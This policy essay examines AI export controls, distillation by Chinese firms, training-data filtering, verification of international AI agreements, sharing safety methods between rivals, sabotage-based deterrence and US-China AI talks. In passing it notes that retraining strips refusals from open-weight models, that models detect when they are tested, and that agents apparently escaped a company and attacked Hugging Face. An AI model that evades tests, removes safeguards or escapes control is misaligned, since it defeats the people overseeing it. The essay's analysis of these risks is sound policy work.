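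The order took the same legal form as the private letters Commerce often sends to tell a company that it needs a licence to sell chips or equipment to a particular Chinese buyer. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls its breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. The order also treated use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to three opinions that the bureau had issued between 2009 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

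The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Access control can therefore work within hours and can lead a developer to add a safeguard. But it works best on companies that keep their models on their own servers and obey the law. The same order could not have recalled Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. Because the order singled out one company in private, other developers had little guidance on how to avoid a similar one. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised the episode as ad hoc policymaking.

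The US government no longer has a standing rule on exporting model weights. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The licence requirement applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

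### Distillation and missing safeguards

A rival can copy much of what a hosted model does by asking it questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, not many more than a busy programmer might have. Any one account may look ordinary, so a developer has to find accounts that act together.

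OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies added that the practice strengthened China's military and cyberattack capabilities. The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to the advisory described in the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

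China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral method used worldwide, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that the United States wants a monopoly. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US government acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

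The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers regularly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But that doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts to break a supplier's terms. The claim that the government was "likely" aware is weaker, because it is a judgment by intelligence officials and the press accounts include no evidence for it.

Anthropic also argued that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is true of filters and account checks, but less certain for refusals, because a developer that copies a model can train its own version to refuse. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, one of the companies that the agencies accused, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests. Chinese models' weaker results on biology questions are consistent with Anthropic's argument, but a developer that put little effort into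 refusals would get the same results without copying.

### Making open weights harder to retrain

People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising way to make protection last longer.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model even when someone later tries to add it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then retrained them on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated subjects, and it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

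Filtering dangerous information out of training data is cheap enough for a small developer. But the filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. These models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

Defences added after training have a poorer record. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that some defences that had passed their designers' tests failed after small changes to the attack.

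Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. A model can still be a good programming assistant if its training data leaves out how to make a pathogen more infectious, but it can't repair software well if the data leaves out flaws that an attacker could exploit. Filtering also doesn't stop a defence ministry from using a model to rank targets, since the ministry can train the model on its own data.

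### Four months for defenders

If open models eventually match the abilities of closed ones, restrictions can at best delay the spread of those abilities. Epoch AI put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are averages of test results, and an open model may match a closed one on a benchmark but still be worse at long or unusual tasks.

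Helen Toner of CSET has argued that a delay like this is worth having. Her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* rejected trying to permanently prevent dangerous abilities from spreading, because each one gets cheaper soon after the first company achieves it. She called the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare, so on this view denying access is worthwhile only if defenders use that time.

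The value of each extra month before open models catch up depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, its developer warns the software's makers at once, and every two months half of the users without the repair install it. After four months, when an open model can find the same flaw, a quarter of users are still exposed. If chip controls delay the open model by another two months, an eighth of users are still exposed when it arrives. The extra time helps much less if nobody has told the makers about the flaw.

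In 2026 some defenders got a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to members of its Glasswing programme, who used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In late June the government approved access for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown reports that another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. President Trump's order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information on software flaws.

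This shows that defenders received the tools, but not how many flaws they repaired before attackers could find them. Early access also leaves out most of the people who need it. A small hospital abroad, for example, will not be a trusted partner, and it may take months to install a repair that a large cloud company makes in a day.

The June directive used up some of the same time by cutting off Mythos's defensive users for two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month lead. An attacker with a downloaded model could keep working during those weeks.

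### Does denial make rivals less careful?

Critics think that denying chips and models to a rival could make the rival more dangerous. A country that believes its rival wants to hold it back has more reason to fear losing, and a developer short of chips may cut safety research first. China's commerce ministry already describes American policy as suppressing competition. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Huang and his allies also object that export curbs hand the Chinese market to Huawei. If Huawei's chips become good enough, the United States will also lose its means of control.

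Supporters of denial reply that a larger lead lets the leader be careful. Either side could be right under the race model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If denial raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If enmity instead rises to 0.9, safety falls to about 0.33. Denial makes the leader safer only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to know whether it does.

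The argument for a larger lead also treats the United States as a single competitor. Under Anthropic's revised policy, a pause depends on the company's lead over its competitors, which include OpenAI and Google. Export controls don't slow those two down, so cutting off Chinese companies may leave American companies racing each other about as fast as before.

A shortage of chips is an even weaker explanation for poor safety work in China. DeepSeek needs no chips to publish a safety framework, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for extra safety testing while the company was on the Entity List. The explanation is more plausible for filters, monitoring and alignment research, which a developer with few chips could not run on a large scale.

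### Pricing computing power to reward safety

A government could change what computing power costs instead of refusing to sell it. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). In their model, competing developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The researchers calculated how developers would split their spending if none could gain by changing its own split.

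Researchers found that when developers are alike, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does. Suppose that performance rises in proportion to computing power and safety rises with its square root. If a higher price halves the computing power each developer buys, performance falls by 50% but safety falls by only 29%, so developers end up with more safety for each unit of performance. If safety instead grows faster with computing power than performance does, the same price rise does harm. Making chips scarcer could therefore help or harm safety, and researchers don't know which case is closer to reality.

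Subsidies can work better than a general price rise. A large enough subsidy to one developer could make the chance of disaster as low as the government liked, because competitors would fall too far behind to push that developer into taking risks. Subsidizing the more productive developer was often better than subsidizing a weaker one, and subsidizing a developer that took safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduced the danger too.

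But subsidizing a developer that was only somewhat more cautious often made things worse, because it could intensify the race without giving that developer a secure lead. This is a serious problem in practice, because the two developers with the best safety grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, are close together. A government would also be choosing a winner and giving it great power over the market.

A government could offer cheaper computing power for particular work, such as outside testing or alignment research, to any developer that let inspectors check how it used the machines. This would avoid choosing a winner. The same idea could apply to exports. The January rule already attaches conditions to chip sales to China, and a licence could also require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities and share the results. This would give Chinese companies a reason to do more safety work,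 which a flat ban does not. But the offer would exclude the People's Liberation Army, and a company that can rent chips through an intermediary could ignore the conditions.

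## Could rival states verify, share or enforce safety?

A government that sells chips on condition that the buyer tests its models has to check whether the buyer did. Rival states would have the same problem with any promise about military AI, and would have to do the checking in each other's most secret buildings. Researchers have designed ways to check without exposing the models, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. States could also share safety methods with a rival, as the United States once did with locks for nuclear weapons, or threaten to sabotage an AI project they fear.

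### What each kind of check could show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how a state could check a rival that was determined to cheat. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been peer reviewed. According to the paper, inspectors would have to confirm four things: that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that they meet the agreed rules, that known data centres run no large undeclared jobs, and that the rival has no hidden data centres.

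Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle do the whole job, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | The inspecting state may not trust the chip's maker, and researchers have often broken such features | Versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
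| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips match the declared work | A tap could also be used to spy | Engineers still need suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
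| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres, secret orders, intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings | States already do this |

Inspectors on site would support several of these layers by counting chips, looking for tampering and checking the monitoring devices.

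A cheating state will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build the hidden centre. Adding detection methods would help, since three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of finding the centre have an 87.5% chance together. Real methods aren't fully independent, because a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

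Human sources have exposed large secret programmes before, but slowly. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet Union's illegal programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) starts from several possible agreements and examines how states could verify each one. This approach is sensible because agreements differ in the evidence they need. A state can prove that one model passed a test without opening all its data centres, but it has to account for every large group of chips it owns to prove that it runs no untested models.

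### Checking one military data centre

Suppose two rival states agree that their large military data centres will run only models that have passed a test for unrequested cyberattacks. One state owns a centre with 10,000 AI chips, and the other wants proof that the centre complies. The steps below use invented numbers and adapt methods that Baker and colleagues describe.

1. The owner declares the centre, its chips and the models it runs. For each model it provides a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the model from it.
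2. The owner brings the model to a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both states help to secure. The inspecting state supplies the machines and guards them against tampering. The owner controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves.
3. The cluster checks the fingerprint and runs the test. The owner doesn't see the questions in advance, so it can't train the model to pass them. Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, which is one bit of information. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so the inspectors can't smuggle it out in the test result.
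4. Network taps in the data centre record a random sample of the data passing between chips. The trusted cluster repeats the sampled jobs with the approved model and compares the results, allowing for small differences between runs. If 1% of jobs secretly use another model, a sample of 300 jobs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% do, the chance is only about 26%.
5. Meters measure the chips' power use. If the declared jobs explain too little of it, the chips are doing something else. A 5% margin of error would still leave room for 500 chips to do undeclared work.
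6. Inspectors trace a random sample of chips from the factory to their present location, to find out whether any have gone to an undeclared site. Intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres, and staff can report violations through a protected channel.

The owner never hands over its model, but it must let a rival's devices into a military building. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs for the devices, scan them and take some apart at random. The owner's staff could escort inspectors everywhere, as in nuclear arms control. An army might accept this in peacetime if it badly wanted the same access to its rival.

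Software updates would strain the arrangement because retraining changes a model's fingerprint, so every new version would need another visit to the trusted cluster. In a war, commanders would not want to wait for an enemy's inspectors to approve a repair. The two states could exempt small updates, but very little training can remove a model's refusals, so the exemption would also allow one of the most important changes to catch.

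Even a perfect verification scheme would prove only that the model had passed the test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to write technical rules that reliably achieve a policy's aims.

Their scheme also covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for months. They concede that smaller systems are often enough for narrow military uses. A model that ranks targets could run on a few dozen chips, and a drone carries its own computer. This kind of verification is therefore better suited to limiting the most powerful general-purpose models than to checking whether an army tested its targeting software.

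### What states would still have to build

Several companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which lets a program process data that stays hidden from everyone but its owner. The British AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. A foreign army with physical control of the chips would have a better chance of breaking their security than most hackers.

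Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. Nvidia shipped almost four million data-centre processors in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors are attractive mainly because engineers could add some versions to existing data centres without replacing the chips. States would still need to design the devices, build trusted clusters and pay experts to test both by attacking them. This would probably take years, so a government that waits for a crisis before funding the work will have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers.

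As training methods improve, dangerous models will also need fewer chips, so a verification scheme designed for thousands of chips could miss them, and they could fall below the size thresholds in AI laws. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the newest systems while defenders prepare, rather than as a permanent ban.

All of this requires governments that want an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes substantial political will. It also says the United States might not need cooperation if strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved its lead. Chip rental and model distillation in 2026 make that alternative look difficult too.

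### When states helped an enemy be safe

Rivals can make each other safer without inspections. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in the early 1960s and told the Soviet Union about them. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, so they had a selfish reason to help prevent one. But the United States refused to share the technology with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan in the 2000s.

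In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these decisions and argues that the outcome depends on how complicated the technology is and how well the two countries' experts know each other. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex device takes long contact between engineers, who may have to discuss how the weapon itself works. Governments rarely allow that between strangers. The Soviet Union needed only the basic idea of the lock. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together closely enough for the United States to help with more advanced protection. American contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories were newer, and they broke down amid accusations of spying.

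The recipient also has to trust the donor. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, with equipment such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, but had held back the locks. Some American officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistanis suspected that the locks might contain a secret switch for disabling their bombs.

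Some AI safety methods are as easy to share as the idea of putting a lock on a bomb. For example, researchers have published how to filter dangerous biology out of training data, and anyone can copy their methods. Helping a rival find out why its drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks is harder, because the engineers would need to see the drone's sensors, data and errors. Sharing is also harder for AI because a method that makes a targeting model more accurate or obedient makes it a better weapon, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive.

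### Which safety research could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to current research. It considers four dangers: joint work could speed up AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, leak sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

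They find that verification methods and shared safety protocols are probably suitable for cooperation. An agreed procedure for reporting incidents, for instance, reveals little about how to build a stronger model. Both sides also need to examine verification devices before they can trust them, so working on the devices together removes a later obstacle.

Evaluations are more sensitive to share. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon relies on knowledge of what makes such weapons work, and the questions could reveal some of it. States could still exchange advice on running tests, such as how to keep a model from cheating, without sharing the questions. Shared infrastructure carries the clearest risk of hidden flaws, because each side would run software that the other had helped write.

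This leaves out much of the safety work that armed forces need most. American testers know how their targeting systems fail in snow or against camouflage, but an enemy could use that knowledge to hide from those systems. Rivals are therefore likely to share methods for preventing accidents that would hurt both of them, but keep the reliability of particular weapons secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

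*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI by itself, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

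An attack on an AI project would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An important warning sign would be AI that does AI research with little human help, since each improvement could speed up the next. Rivals could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch a cyberattack on its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

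Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way because sabotage is relatively easy. A huge data centre is hard to hide, cannot move and needs constant electricity and cooling. In their view, a state that expects sabotage has little reason to race for superintelligence. Its rivals have good reason to sabotage it, because they would suffer whether the state controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

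Their conclusion depends on how much success is worth. Suppose a bid costs 1 unit and success is worth 10. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the bid still returns an average of 2 units for the 1 spent, so a government that cares only about the average should try. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter it, unless the attack also did other harm, such as starting a wider war. If success were worth 100, sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time.

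Critics also doubt that a state could recognise a bid for superintelligence in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outward signs such as chips and data centres are poor measures of how close a project is to superintelligence. False alarms could be as dangerous as missed bids. Suppose that one in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency identifies 90% of the real bids but also raises an alarm about 10% of the ordinary projects. Only about 16% of its alarms would be real.

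The threshold is unclear as well. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments around the world can detect, but a company hands its research over to AI gradually. When AI does half the research, one government might see a dangerous bid while another sees ordinary progress. A state that doesn't know its rival's threshold can cross it by accident.

The most serious worry is escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that comparing mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so a leader who does nothing stays safe. MAIM requires a state to strike first, to prevent something that may never happen. Past preventive strikes have a mixed record. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981,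 Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never required perfect intelligence or exact red lines, and that companies with thousands of employees struggle to keep secrets from foreign spies. States could also agree on which signs they consider dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments limit escalation by making clear how they would respond at each stage and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

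The reply about spying is convincing for large American companies, but less so for a military laboratory that publishes nothing. The reply about red lines brings back part of the problem MAIM was meant to avoid, because rivals would have to negotiate a line and then check whether anyone had crossed it. Many of the methods Baker and colleagues describe could reduce false alarms, so even a state that relies on deterrence has a reason to pay for verification.

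### An incident channel and an unwritten promise

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they have agreed to very little that either could verify. President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to begin a wider dialogue, which would reportedly meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days before that summit, and China Daily described those discussions as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

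The governments disagreed even about what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues' analysis suggests this is a reasonable place to start, as long as the exchange covers how to run tests and leaves out the most sensitive questions.

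The warning channel could be useful soon. If agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese one, an early warning might keep the Chinese government from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government. The warning would matter more if states were also threatening to sabotage each other's projects. But a government can only warn of an escape it knows about, and OpenAI didn't discover that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended.

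The presidents announced no major breakthrough when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue has formally begun. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

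The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which could rule out a drone that selects its own targets. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would allow the drone if a person ordered the operation. Neither version would stop an officer from taking only a minute to approve a list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic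 Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Wider politics could also end the talks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes American support for international inspectors unlikely while he is in office. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips three days before the two presidents met, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

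### An actor that signs nothing

Some of these methods work without the other side's consent. The table considers a hostile state or group that refuses every agreement.

| Route | What others could do anyway | What it would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Use intelligence to look for large data centres; sell only chips with built-in checks | Which models a hidden or closed site runs; small systems; home-made chips |
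| Sharing | Publish safety methods that the actor may choose to copy | Safeguards the actor doesn't want, such as a refusal to help with its own attacks |
| Sabotage | Delay a large project that intelligence agencies have found | Drones, small models and copies of weights stored elsewhere |

Checks built into chips could apply most widely. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would stop working unless they regularly received proof of compliance. A state that bought such chips would be subject to the check even if it had signed no agreement, but a foreign power could use the same mechanism to switch off that state's computers. This would give China an even stronger reason to buy from Huawei, just as Pakistan had reason to distrust American locks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, though a hostile state might trust none of them.

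Publishing safety methods may do the most to make a rival army's AI safer, with the fewest drawbacks. Chinese military writers already worry about unreliable data and systems that fail in the field, so their army has reason to copy a better test even without a treaty. If the publisher chooses the method carefully, it reveals nothing about its own weapons. A rival army will still leave out any safety work that protects only foreigners or its own government's critics.

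Sabotage is a poor way to make a careless rival test its AI systems properly. A government might risk war to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but it is very unlikely to do so over an untested targeting program. Bombing a data centre also would not improve the software already installed in thousands of drones. Sabotage would be even less effective against hackers who run a downloaded model on a few rented machines, because they have no large project to inspect or destroy. To defend against them, other states have to rely on ordinary measures, such as repairing vulnerable software and cutting off the hackers' accounts and servers.
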